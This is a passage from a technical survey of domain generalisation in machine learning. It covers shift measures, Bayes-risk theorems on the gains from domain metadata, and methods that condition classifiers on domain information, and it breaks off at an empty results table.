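Zhu and colleagues attribute such results to a rule shared across domains. A shared rule would explain why telling the classifier about the domain does not help, but DomainBed's first release compared pooled ERM only with other domain-blind methods. It does not explain why one of these methods, CORAL, fails to improve on ERM, because both classifiers receive the same input. The pooled Bayes risk limits both of them whether or not the best rule changes between domains, so a tie between domain-blind methods is no evidence that the rule is shared.

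More direct evidence would come from measuring how the domains differ. Ye and colleagues do this by training a network to distinguish labelled examples of the training domains from labelled examples of the test domain. To succeed, the network has to find features that differ between the two, or whose relation to the label differs. Ye and colleagues then estimate how common each feature value $z$ is in the training data, $p(z)$, and in the test data, $q(z)$. They call the set of values that occur in only one of the two $\mathcal{S}$, and the set of values that occur in both $\mathcal{T}$, and define

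$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y|z) - q(y|z)|\,dz.$$

The first is *diversity shift*, which measures how much of the data has features found only in training or only in test data. The second is *correlation shift*, which measures how much the label probabilities differ between training and test data for the features they share. Both lie between 0 and 1.

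Suppose Anna is the training domain, Ben is the test domain and their two phrases are the feature. In the posterior-drift example, both use each phrase half the time, but when they write "works fine", Anna gives a high mark 80% of the time and Ben 30%. Diversity shift is then 0 and correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25$. (The actual procedure balances the labels first, which we skip here.) If Anna writes only in French and Ben only in English, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0.

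Both measures are 0 in the covariate-shift example because the two reviewers use the same two phrases and attach the same label probabilities to them. The 2026 paper *Rethinking GA2Ms* calls diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift, but Ye and colleagues' measure of diversity shift leaves out changes in how often shared values occur.

Zhang and colleagues measure the shifts differently. They define *concept shift* as the share of images that the training domains' labelling rule and the test domains' rule would label differently. Neither rule is available as a formula, so they train one network on each set of domains and use the networks in place of the rules. The share can differ between training and test images, so they report it for both. To measure covariate shift, they look for two networks whose rate of disagreement changes as much as possible between the training and test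 inputs.

Three datasets appear in both studies:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.43 and 0.54 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.25 and 0.61 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.35 and 0.51 |

The two studies rank the datasets in the same order by how much the inputs differ, but they seem to contradict each other about the labels. The first study finds that the relation between features and labels is stable in PACS, while the second finds that the rules give different labels to about half the images.

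A network trained on photographs may mislabel sketches simply because it has never seen any, so the high concept-shift figures are not good evidence that the domains follow different labelling rules. In the earlier threshold example, with cut-offs at 1 and 5, a simple classifier trained on the first domain labels everything in the second positive, and one trained on the second labels everything in the first negative. Each mislabels half of the other domain, so the measured concept shift is 0.5 in both directions, even though a universal Bayes classifier exists.

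The accuracy figures also suggest that at least one of the shift measurements is wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier's test error is at least the larger concept-shift figure minus both the covariate shift and the training error. So on PACS, a classifier with no training error would get at least $0.54 - 0.33 = 21\%$ of the test images wrong. ERM++ with ViT-B got only about 3% wrong, though the comparison is inexact because it trained on three styles and Zhang and colleagues used two. Either the networks give too high an estimate of the concept shift, or the search for disagreeing networks gives too low an estimate of the covariate shift.

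The correlation-shift figures are also weak evidence, but in the other direction. Correlation shift counts only feature values that occur on both sides, so it can't exceed $1 - D_{\text{div}}$, the average share of the data that overlaps. This ceiling is 0.19 for PACS and 0.08 for Terra Incognita, which has a diversity shift of 0.92, so an estimate of 0.00 is not surprising for these datasets even if the rules differ. The 0.00 for Office-Home is more informative because its ceiling is 0.83. The estimates can also be noisy. Camelyon17's estimated diversity shift is 1.07 ± 0.80, above the theoretical maximum of 1.

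Ye and colleagues also assume that all domains share a labelling rule, and they attribute correlation shift to incidental features such as colour or background. Their measurements are compatible with a shared rule but don't establish one. For PACS and Office-Home, the better evidence for a shared rule is still that people can easily name the objects in any style.

### Which methods win under which shift

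Ye and colleagues also compared the methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three with mainly correlation shift. These three were Colored MNIST, CelebA (recognising blond hair in photographs where hair colour correlates with gender) and NICO, a predecessor of NICO++. On each dataset, a method gained a point if its accuracy was higher than pooled ERM's by more than ERM's margin of error, and lost a point if it was lower by more than that margin.

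No method beat ERM in both groups. MMD and RSC each scored +2 under diversity shift and −1 under correlation shift. DRO and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, each scored −1 under diversity shift and +1 under correlation shift.

The scoring exaggerates small differences. Pooled ERM's margin of error on PACS rounds to 0.0, so an accuracy advantage of 0.1 percentage points was enough to raise an algorithm's score by one. MMD scored +2 under diversity shift even though its average accuracy was lower than ERM's (69.7% against 70.5%).

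Some methods did much better than ERM on Colored MNIST, but on the two correlation-shift datasets made of real photographs, the best gains were 0.3 points on CelebA and 2.2 points on NICO. So pooled ERM can be hard to beat by much even when covariate shift is not the main difference between domains.

Two methods in the comparison use information about the test domain. Blanchard and colleagues' marginal transfer learning gives the classifier a summary of the domain's unlabelled inputs, and adaptive risk minimisation also adapts to such inputs. Under diversity shift they averaged 69.5% and 69.3%, against 70.5% for ERM, as expected if the rule is shared. But they also fell short of ERM's average under correlation shift, with 62.3% and 62.8% against 63.1%. Colored MNIST and CelebA each had only two training domains, which is hardly enough to learn how a domain's inputs relate to its labels. The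 two methods' failure to beat ERM therefore only weakly supports the shared-rule explanation.

### Pretraining, penalties and small benchmarks

Pretraining may explain part of ERM's strength, because the pretraining data can include domains that are missing from the source data. Teterwak and colleagues looked for benchmark images in LAION-400M, a collection of web images that they took as representative of pretraining data. They sampled 200 images from each dataset and found near-exact copies of 9% of the sampled images from PACS, 8% from Office-Home and 7.5% from DomainNet. They found none for VLCS, Terra Incognita or the two WILDS datasets they checked.

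They also tested CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million captioned web images, without fine-tuning. It labelled 96.1% of PACS correctly but only 23.1% of Terra Incognita. So a high score on PACS sketches may come more from sketches in the pretraining data than from what the network learned from the other three styles. But copies alone can't explain the gains from better pretraining. On WILDS satellite images, where Teterwak and colleagues found no copies, ERM++ scored 54.8% with DINOv2 weights and 48.1% with a ResNet-50.

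This explanation fits well with a shared rule, because pretraining can help a network find the rule by supplying examples of styles missing from the source domains.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers another explanation. Many specialised methods minimise the training loss and a penalty together. If the two conflict, the classifier fits the training data less well, which can hurt performance on new domains more than the penalty helps. The paper instead minimises the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training loss, and its results support the hypothesis on most of the problems tested.

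Some of DomainBed's results fit this explanation. On DomainNet, invariant risk minimisation, which adds a penalty, scored 35.7%, while pooled ERM scored 41.2%. CORAL also adds a penalty but scored 41.8%, so not every penalty lowers the score. This explanation can hold whether or not the domains share a rule, because a badly chosen penalty can worsen the fit under any kind of shift.

The benchmarks may also be too small to reveal real differences. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) points out that PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet have only four or six domains each, too few to compare methods on the hardest domains. Zhang and colleagues also found that pooled ERM's accuracy on PACS had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across random seeds, eight times as much as on NICO++. With that much variation, a true gain of half a point can easily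 go undetected.

More domains would help, but the choice of domains matters too. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should combine large covariate shift with small concept shift, since no method can learn a test domain's rule if the training data contradict it. This standard is sensible for comparing domain-blind methods, but it leaves out the cases where the best rule changes with the domain and a classifier can use metadata to choose the right one.

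## How much domain information can gain when the best rule changes

Suppose two equally large groups of annotators label sentences as offensive or harmless. The groups have the same usual label for 70% of the sentences and opposite usual labels for the other 30%. Each annotator gives their group's usual label 90% of the time. Both groups receive the same mix of sentences, so the text doesn't help predict which group labelled it.

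A classifier given only the text gets at least 10% of the labels wrong where the groups agree. On the disputed sentences, each label has a probability of 50%, so it gets half of them wrong whatever it predicts. Its lowest possible error rate is $0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 22\%$. A classifier also given the group can always predict that group's usual label, which lowers the error rate by 12 percentage points, to 10%.

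*Domain Generalization* proves three theorems about these gains. Two bound the gain from metadata, and the third bounds what a classifier could still gain from knowing the domain completely.

### Three Bayes risks

The theorems compare the lowest possible error rates when a predictor uses the input alone, the input and the metadata, or the input and the domain itself.

$$R^*_{\text{pool}} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[1 - \max_k P(Y = k \mid X)\big]$$

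$$R^*_{\text{DI}} = \mathbb{E}_{X,M}\big[1 - \max_k P(Y = k \mid X, M)\big]$$

$$R^*_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{X,D}\big[1 - \max_k P(Y = k \mid X, D)\big]$$

The three risks always satisfy $R^*_{\text{pool}} \geq R^*_{\text{DI}} \geq R^*_{\text{full}}$. The first inequality holds because a classifier that receives $m$ can ignore it, so the best $f(x, m)$ is at least as good as the best $f(x)$. For the second, the best $f(x, m, d)$ is at least as good as the best $f(x, m)$ for the same reason. Since $(X, Y)$ is independent of $M$ given $D$, the metadata adds nothing once the domain is known, so the best $f(x, d)$ is as good as the best $f(x, m, d)$.

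In the example, the three Bayes risks are 22%, 10% and 10%. The last two are equal because the group determines how an annotator labels. The remaining 10% comes from annotators departing from their usual labels, which is impossible to predict even with full knowledge of the domain.

### Theorem 1: the cost of disagreements

Write $f^*_{\text{DI}}(x, m)$ for the most probable label given the input and the metadata, and $\gamma(x, m)$ for its *margin*, the probability of that label minus the probability of the runner-up. In the example, the margin is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ throughout. Theorem 1 states that

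$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X, M)\,\mathbf{1}[f^*_{\text{pool}}(X) \neq f^*_{\text{DI}}(X, M)]\big] \;\leq\; R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \;\leq\; P\big(f^*_{\text{pool}}(X) \neq f^*_{\text{DI}}(X, M)\big).$$

The gain is thus at most the probability that the two classifiers disagree, and at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by its margin. The proof has four steps:

1. Since the pooled posterior is an average over the metadata, we can compare the two classifiers one pair $(x, m)$ at a time.
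2. If both predict the same label for a pair, they are equally likely to be right.
3. If they differ, the informed classifier has the most probable label and the pooled one has at best the runner-up. The informed classifier is then more likely to be right, by at least $\gamma(x, m)$ and at most 1.
4. Averaging over all pairs gives the two bounds.

On the disputed sentences, the two labels are tied for the pooled classifier, so suppose it always predicts the first group's label. It then differs from the informed classifier whenever an annotator from the second group labels a disputed sentence, which is 15% of the time. The lower bound is $0.8 \times 15\% = 12$ points and the upper bound is 15 points.

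The true gain of 12 points equals the lower bound, as it always does with two labels, because the pooled classifier's label is then the runner-up. With more labels, the pooled classifier's label can be less likely to be right than the runner-up. Suppose one group of reviewers gives a sentence five, four or three stars with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an equally large group gives it those ratings with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. The pooled classifier predicts three stars, which has the highest average probability, at 50%. In the first group, three stars is right 10% of the time and five stars is right 60% of the time. The informed classifier therefore gains 50 points there, although the margin between five stars and the runner-up, four stars, is only 30 points.

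The gain reaches the upper bound when the text and the metadata together determine the label. It is zero only if the two classifiers never disagree, or disagree only where the informed classifier has a tie for the most likely label.

### Theorem 2: a guaranteed gain under posterior drift

Theorem 2 replaces the comparison with the pooled classifier by a direct measure of how much the best label varies with the metadata. It applies to a class of problems that meet two conditions, for some positive $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$:

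$$\gamma(x, m) \geq \gamma \;\text{ for all } x \text{ and } m, \qquad P\big(f^*_{\text{DI}}(X, M) \neq f^*_{\text{DI}}(X, M')\big) \geq \varepsilon.$$

Here $M$ and $M'$ are two independent draws from the metadata that can accompany the input $X$. To estimate $\varepsilon$ in the example, one would pick a sentence at random, then two annotators, and check whether their groups' usual labels differ. For every problem in the class,

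$$R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \geq \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}.$$

This holds because when the informed classifier gives different labels for $M$ and $M'$, at least one label differs from the pooled classifier's. The probability of different labels is thus at most twice the probability that the informed and pooled classifiers disagree. The two classifiers therefore disagree with probability at least $\varepsilon/2$, and by Theorem 1 each disagreement adds at least $\gamma$ to the gain.

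Two random annotators have different usual labels for 15% of sentences, because 30% of sentences are disputed and half of all pairs contain one annotator from each group. Theorem 2 then guarantees a gain of at least $0.8 \times 0.15 / 2 = 0.06$, or 6 points, which is half the true gain. The bound is closer to the true gain when one group is small. If the groups disagree on every sentence and one has only 5% of the annotators, two random annotators differ $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of the time. The guarantee is then 3.8 points, and the true gain is 4 points. The factor of one half in the theorem therefore cannot be much larger in general.

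Uneven group sizes also reduce the gain. In the case with 30% disputed sentences, if the groups instead have 80% and 20% of the annotators, the pooled classifier follows the larger group's rule and is wrong on 26% of the disputed labels, compared with 50% when the groups are equal. Its overall error rate is 14.8%, so using metadata that identifies the group lowers the error rate by only 4.8 percentage points. The smaller group's error rate falls from 34% to 10%, while the larger group's stays at 10%.

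### Imperfect metadata and Theorem 3

Real metadata rarely identifies a group with certainty. Suppose the groups are equal again and an annotator's profile points to the correct group 75% of the time. On a disputed sentence, the label the profile suggests is right with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$. The informed error rate is then $0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 16\%$, which is 6 points better than pooling. Knowing the group with certainty would gain another 6 points.

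Theorem 3 bounds the part that remains. Let $\tilde\gamma(x, d)$ be the margin when the domain is known, and let $f^*_{\text{full}}(x, d)$ be the most probable label in that domain. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde\gamma(X, D)\,\mathbf{1}[f^*_{\text{full}}(X, D) \neq f^*_{\text{DI}}(X, M)]\big] \;\leq\; R^*_{\text{DI}} - R^*_{\text{full}} \;\leq\; P\big(f^*_{\text{full}}(X, D) \neq f^*_{\text{DI}}(X, M)\big).$$

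For the proof, fix an input $x$, a domain $d$ and metadata $m$. Because $m$ adds nothing once $d$ is known, the probability of each label is $P(Y = k \mid x, d)$. The full classifier picks the largest of these probabilities. If the informed classifier picks a different label, it is less likely to be right, by at least $\tilde\gamma(x, d)$ and at most 1, and averaging completes the argument. (The printed proof in *Domain Generalization* swaps the arguments of the two classifiers, giving the metadata to the full one and the domain to the informed one. The slip does not affect the theorem.)

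With the 75% profiles, the informed classifier chooses the wrong group's label for a quarter of the disputed sentences, or 7.5% of all sentences. The remaining gap must therefore be between $0.8 \times 7.5 = 6$ and 7.5 points, and it is 6. The earlier result of Blanchard and colleagues covered only metadata that fully determines the posterior. Theorem 3 also covers metadata that does not, and it shows that for the gap to be zero, the metadata need only determine the best label, not all the label probabilities.

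The table combines the two group sizes with the two kinds of metadata.

| Group sizes | Profile points to the correct group | Pooled error | Informed error | Full-knowledge error | Gain from metadata | Gain guaranteed by Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | always | 22% | 10% | 10% | 12 points | 6 points |
| 50% and 50% | 75% of the time | 22% | 16% | 10% | 6 points | 3 points |
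| 80% and 20% | always | 14.8% | 10% | 10% | 4.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 80% and 20% | 75% of the time | 14.8% | 14.8% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the profile is informative but does not improve accuracy. When it indicates the smaller group, the annotator still belongs to the larger one with probability $0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15) \approx 57\%$, so the best guess remains the larger group's label. The profile improves accuracy only if it is correct more than 80% of the time. At 90%, it adds 2.4 points, half the gain from perfect metadata.

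So posterior drift alone doesn't guarantee a gain. The two conditions of Theorem 2 concern $P(Y \mid X, M)$, so they can fail even when the domains differ greatly, if the available metadata never changes the best guess.

### The ceiling on domain-blind methods

A domain-blind method produces a classifier that depends on $x$ alone, so feature alignment or reweighting in training cannot lower its average error rate below $R^*_{\text{pool}}$. If pooled ERM reaches 23% in the example with equal groups, a domain-blind method can improve on it by at most one percentage point, while a classifier that knows the group could improve on it by 13.

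With enough domains, pooled ERM also gets close to the best function of $x$ in its class, whatever the kind of shift. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) is an earlier version of the paper by Gouk and colleagues. It concludes that anyone who claims to beat ERM should prove a faster rate or at least a better constant, or show that the chosen models can extrapolate to new domains without more data.

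Pooled ERM should therefore be hard to beat among domain-blind methods even under posterior drift. This agrees with a result in *Domain Generalization* on sentiment labels from many annotators, who often disagreed. Pooled ERM scored 49.1%, and three other domain-blind methods scored between 48.1% and 49.1%.

The ceiling applies to the average over the whole population of domains, so a domain-blind method can beat the pooled optimum on particular test domains. A pooled classifier that follows the first group has an error rate of 10% on that group and 34% on the second. One that follows the second group has the reverse error rates. Both average 22%, but if three of four test annotators come from the second group, the second classifier's error rate is 16% and the first's is 28%. With only a few test domains, a method can look better by chance.

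Domain-blind methods can also differ in how they spread the same average error across domains. A classifier that tosses a coin on every disputed sentence has an error rate of 22% on both groups. Compared with a classifier that sides with one group, it has a lower error on the worse-off group but the same average error. Li and colleagues relate the two measures with a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the error on most domains by the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation between domains. That standard deviation is 12 points for the classifier that sides with one group and zero for the one that tosses a coin.

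### What the guarantees assume

Theorem 2 requires a margin of at least $\gamma$ for every input and every value of the metadata, so a single sentence on which one group is evenly split reduces the guaranteed gain to zero. This requirement can be relaxed: if the margin falls below $\gamma$ for at most a share $\delta$ of the pairs $(x, m)$, the same proof gives a gain of at least $\gamma(\varepsilon/2 - \delta)$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the guaranteed gain is 4.4 points instead of 6. Theorem 1 needs no minimum margin because it averages the margins over the disagreements.

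The margins are harder to know in real data. In the sentiment dataset, two annotators labeled a sentence about the appearance of old people "very positive", two labeled it "somewhat positive" and one labeled it "very negative". If each annotator has a firm opinion and would give the same label again, metadata that revealed those opinions could reduce the error rate on this sentence from 60% to zero. If every annotator is instead unsure and chooses among the three labels with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the error rate is 60% however much we know about the annotator. One label from each annotator can't distinguish these explanations, so frequent disagreement alone doesn't establish a large gain.

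The theorems also assume that test domains come from the same population as the training domains. Suppose that a profile points to the correct group 75% of the time in training, but only 25% of the time in the test population. The informed classifier then chooses the wrong group's label on 75% of disputed sentences, and its error rate on those sentences is 70%. Its overall error rate is 28%, compared with 22% for a classifier that ignores the profile. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) proposes detecting such failures at test time and switching to a domain-invariant model.

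Rosenfeld and colleagues also find that, for domain-blind classifiers facing an adversary, extrapolating beyond mixtures of the training domains takes much more computation than interpolating between them, but not much more data. Their result gives no guarantee for a classifier that uses metadata whose meaning has changed.

Finally, all three Bayes risks describe classifiers that know the relevant probabilities exactly, as if the learner had unlimited data. With limited data, each trained classifier has some excess error above its own Bayes risk, and the difference between the two is

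$$R(\hat f_{\text{pool}}) - R(\hat f_{\text{DI}}) = \underbrace{R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}}}_{\text{gain in Bayes risk}} + \text{excess}_{\text{pool}} - \text{excess}_{\text{DI}}.$$

If the pooled classifier has an excess risk of 2 points and the informed one has 8, a 12-point gain in Bayes risk shrinks to a 6-point gain in actual risk, and a 6-point gain disappears.

The informed classifier may well have the larger excess, because it also has to learn what the metadata means, and each domain provides only one example of that. Suppose a learner using the 75% profiles only has to decide whether to trust them or do the opposite. With three training annotators, there is about a 16% chance that most of their profiles point to the wrong group, which makes the learner adopt the reversed rule. With ten annotators, the chance is about 2%.

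Blanchard and colleagues prove that their kernel method, which uses a domain's unlabelled inputs as metadata, approaches the informed Bayes risk, the lowest risk possible with that information, as the number of domains and the number of examples in each grow without limit. The number of domains must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of examples per domain, but no faster than some power of that number. The proof does not show that the method gets close to this risk with a realistic number of domains. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* also leaves the behaviour with limited data, and the effect of adding training domains, to future research.

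### Earlier theory of posterior drift

Statisticians had studied posterior drift before, mostly with one source domain and one fixed target. They asked how useful source labels are for the target, and their answers depend on how much the two posteriors can differ.

Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, lets the posterior change as long as the ranking of inputs from least to most likely to be positive stays the same. The posterior drift between Anna and Ben meets this condition, because both are more likely to give a high mark after "works fine" than after "broke in a week". If the shop wants the half of Ben's reviews most likely to have high marks, Anna's data are enough to pick those that say "works fine". In general, the learner ranks inputs using the source labels and sets the cut-off using unlabelled target inputs. Scott proves that this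 method finds as many positives as possible for a given number of selected inputs.

Accuracy isn't protected this way, because the probabilities can cross 50% at a different place in the ranking, as they do for Anna and Ben. For the two groups of annotators, even the order of the sentences differs. Sentences that are 90% likely to offend the first group can be either 90% or 10% likely to offend the second, depending on whether the sentences are disputed.

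Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume that the best label is the same in the source and the target, and only its probability differs. This suits a crowd of workers who are less reliable than experts but still right more often than not. A universal Bayes classifier then exists, so knowing the domain cannot improve accuracy in the limit, and the drift only affects how much data the learner needs. For two labels, let $\eta_P(x)$ and $\eta_Q(x)$ be the probabilities of the positive label in the source and the target. The assumption is that, for some constant $C$ and exponent $r$,

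$$\left|\eta_P(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \geq C\left|\eta_Q(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|^r.$$

A larger $r$ allows the source labels to be much noisier on inputs that are already hard to classify in the target. Cai and Wei show that $n_P$ source examples are then worth about

$$n_P^{(2\beta + d)/(2r\beta + d)}$$

target examples, where $d$ is the number of features and $\beta$ describes how smoothly the target probabilities vary. With $d = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $r = 2$, the exponent is 2/3, so a million source labels are worth about ten thousand target labels, ignoring constants. With $r = 1$, they are worth about a million.

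Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, allow the best label to change, but only in a simple way. They assume that the log-odds of a positive label in the target equal the log-odds in the source plus a linear function of a few features. Label shift is the special case where the function is a constant. In the earlier label-shift example, dividing Anna's odds of a high mark by 36 gives Ben's odds after either phrase, so the learner needs to estimate only one number. Maity and colleagues estimate the adjustment from a small labelled sample of the target. They use the method to predict mortality among British Asians, with the much larger group of people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a health database, as the source. In domain generalisation, the learner has no labels from the target, so it would have to predict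 the adjustment from the metadata.

The most pessimistic result comes from Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*. They treat learning from noisy labels as domain adaptation, with the noisy labels as the source and the correct ones as the target. Their *relative signal strength* measures how much the noisy labels reveal about the correct one at each input. For two labels, it is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\eta_P(x) - \frac{1}{2}}{\eta_Q(x) - \frac{1}{2}},\; 0\right\},$$

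which is zero wherever the source and the target have opposite best labels.

Suppose that this strength exceeds some value $\kappa$ on all but a share $s$ of the inputs. For $K$ labels and $n$ noisy examples, every learning method has an expected excess error, on the hardest problem of this kind, of at least

$$\frac{K - 1}{K}\,s \;+\; \text{a term of order } \frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}.$$

ERM that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most $s$ plus a term that shrinks at nearly the same rate, provided its model class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. More data removes only the second term. No method can therefore do much better than ordinary ERM in the worst case.

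In the two-group example, a classifier is trained on labels from the first group and tested on the second. The best labels differ between the groups on 30% of sentences, so $s = 0.3$, and with unlimited data the bounds are 15 and 30 points. The classifier's error rate on the second group is 34%, which is 24 points above the best possible.

*Domain Generalization* contrasts its "optimistic" view with this pessimism. The two views differ because they assume the learner has different information. A learner with labels from only the first group can't tell which sentences the second group would label differently. In domain generalisation, the learner has labels from both groups and profiles that indicate which group a new annotator resembles. If a new annotator has no profile, the lowest expected error rate is again 22%.

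## Giving the model domain information

The simplest way to give a classifier information about the domain is a *one-hot* code. For a shop with 1,000 customers, this is a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 in the customer's position and 0 everywhere else. The code only identifies the customer, so it doesn't help with new ones, who have no position in the list. If the shop reserves an extra position for customer 1,001, the input there is 0 throughout training, so the training loss never changes its weights and they keep their random starting values. If every new customer gets a code of all zeros instead, the classifier is domain-blind for them and gives them all the same answer to the same sentence.

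The alternatives describe a domain by a sample of its unlabelled inputs or in words.

### Comparing samples of inputs

The kernel method of Blanchard and colleagues measures how similar two domains' unlabelled samples are, and multiplies this by the similarity of the two inputs:

$$\bar k\big((P_1, x_1), (P_2, x_2)\big) = k_P(P_1, P_2)\; k_X(x_1, x_2).$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the samples. A common choice of $k_P$ takes three steps:

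1. Choose a similarity $k'$ between single inputs, and average it over all pairs with one input from each sample. Do the same for pairs within each sample.
2. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the between-sample average. This gives a squared distance $\delta^2$.
3. Set $k_P = \exp(-\delta^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

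In the label-shift example, "works fine" appears in 76% of Anna's reviews and 27% of Ben's. Suppose a new customer uses the phrase in 70% of her reviews, and let $k'$ be 1 for two reviews with the same phrase and 0 otherwise. Her squared distance is then about 0.007 from Anna and 0.370 from Ben. With $\sigma = 0.5$, her similarity is 0.99 to Anna and 0.48 to Ben.

Training attaches a weight $\alpha_{ij} \geq 0$ to each labelled example. With labels of $+1$ for a high mark and $-1$ for a low one, the prediction for a new domain with sample $P$ is the sign of

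$$f(P, x) = \sum_i k_P(P_i, P) \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, y_{ij}\, k_X(x_{ij}, x).$$

The inner sum is the vote from domain $i$'s examples on the input, and the outer sum weights each domain's vote by its similarity to the new domain. If the vote on "works fine" is $+1$ from Anna's examples and $-1$ from Ben's, the new customer's score is $0.99 - 0.48 = 0.51$, so the prediction is a high mark. Pooling corresponds to $k_P = 1$ for every pair of domains, in which case these two votes would cancel.

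One-hot codes correspond to a $k_P$ that is 1 for a domain paired with itself and a constant $\tau < 1$ for any two different domains. With $\tau = 0$, a new customer's score is zero for every sentence, so the model makes no prediction. With $\tau$ between 0 and 1, every training customer's contribution gets the same weight, whoever the new customer is. Blanchard and colleagues tried such kernels and found that pooling always did better on new domains.

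At test time, the method needs a sample of the new domain's inputs but no retraining. Its main drawback is the size of the kernel matrix, which has ten billion entries for a thousand customers with 100 reviews each. Blanchard and colleagues therefore also approximate the kernel with a finite list of numerical features, so that training time grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

### Averages of unlabelled inputs

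A neural network can learn its own summary of the sample. *Domain2Vec*, which Deshmukh and colleagues proposed in 2018, inspired a module of this kind that Zhu and colleagues built for product reviews:

$$m = \rho\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i)\Big).$$

A small network, $\phi$, turns each unlabelled review into a list of numbers. The module averages these lists, and a second network, $\rho$, transforms the average into a summary. The classifier receives this summary together with the review it has to rate. Since $\phi$ and $\rho$ are trained along with the classifier, the summary can keep whatever information helps predict the labels.

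The transformation applied before averaging affects whether the averages differ between domains. Suppose one domain's inputs are $-1$ and $1$ in equal numbers, while another's are always 0. The plain average is 0 for both. With $\phi(x) = x^2$, the average is 1 for the first domain and 0 for the second.

Adaptive risk minimisation includes a version of this idea. A network computes a context from each unlabelled input, and the classifier receives the average of these contexts. Both methods pair each training example with a sample from its own domain, so the classifier is trained on the kind of summary it will get at test time.

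A simple summary can work about as well as a learned one. Zhu and colleagues also averaged the reviews' embeddings from a pretrained language model, without training $\phi$ or $\rho$. With two language models, the simple average gave accuracies of 68.28% and 73.18%, compared with 68.21% and 73.19% for the Domain2Vec module.

### Examples and descriptions in the context window

An average compresses the sample the same way whatever the current input is. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can instead take the unlabelled examples themselves as input. Gupta and colleagues did this in *Context Is Environment* (2023) by placing the examples in the *context window*, the input that the network processes at once. If the current review is about a kettle, the network can give more weight to what the customer wrote about other kettles. Its output can also depend on the order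 of the examples, which an average ignores.

The window limits how much the network can read. In their main experiment on reviews, Zhu and colleagues put 20 other reviews by the same customer next to the current one, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all, or fewer than 100 per review. This combined text was too long for BERT, which they used for single sentences, so they had to choose a language model with a longer window.

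A description in words is much shorter. For the sentiment labels, Zhu and colleagues wrote the annotator's age, region, politics and other details into the prompt after the sentence. This requires only a profile of each new annotator, not a sample of inputs. Text also works better than a code for unfamiliar values, because a pretrained language model already represents "age 68" and "age 70" as similar and so may give a sensible answer for an age that no training annotator had.

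### Separate classifiers with weights

Neural networks can use weighted votes similar to the kernel method's. D3G (Yao et al., 2024) trains a separate final layer, or *head*, for each training domain and uses the metadata to decide how much weight each head gets in a new domain.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on both of their language datasets. On sentiment labels it scored 54.2%, compared with 49.1% for pooled ERM and 90.5% for domain-informed ERM. On reviews it scored 71.8%, slightly below pooled ERM's 72.2%, a difference within the margin of error. They suggest that the method does worse when there are many domains with little data each. The review data have 1,252 training customers with about 196 reviews each, which is not much for fitting a separate head.

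Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, propose a more elaborate version that gets its weights from unlabelled inputs:

1. Train two encoders. One extracts *content* features for predicting the label, and a penalty discourages them from revealing the domain. The other extracts *style* features that distinguish the domains.
2. Freeze both encoders, and fit one head per training domain on the content features.
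3. Store the style features of each training domain's examples as its fingerprint.
4. For a new domain, compute the same fingerprint from unlabelled inputs, and measure its distance $d_i$ from each stored one. The distance is the least average movement that would turn one set of style features into the other.
5. Keep the $K$ nearest training domains, give each a weight proportional to $\exp(-d_i/\tau)$, and average their heads' scores with these weights.

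With $K = 2$, $\tau = 1$ and distances of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the nearer domain's head scores an input $+2$ and the other head scores it $-1$, the weighted average is about 1.19, so the model predicts the nearer domain's label.

This works only if domains with similar styles have similar labelling rules, which Jiang and colleagues assume. A weighted average of the heads' predictions also can't fall outside their range. If a new customer is stricter than every training customer, the method will treat her as a mixture of more lenient customers.

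Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two WILDS datasets, with five runs on each. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, and its domains are years. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic cameras, with 182 species labels. Its domains are camera locations, 64 of them in training. The table shows average test accuracy for both datasets and, for iWildCam, the macro F1 score, which gives rare and common species equal weight.

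| Method | FMoW accuracy | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
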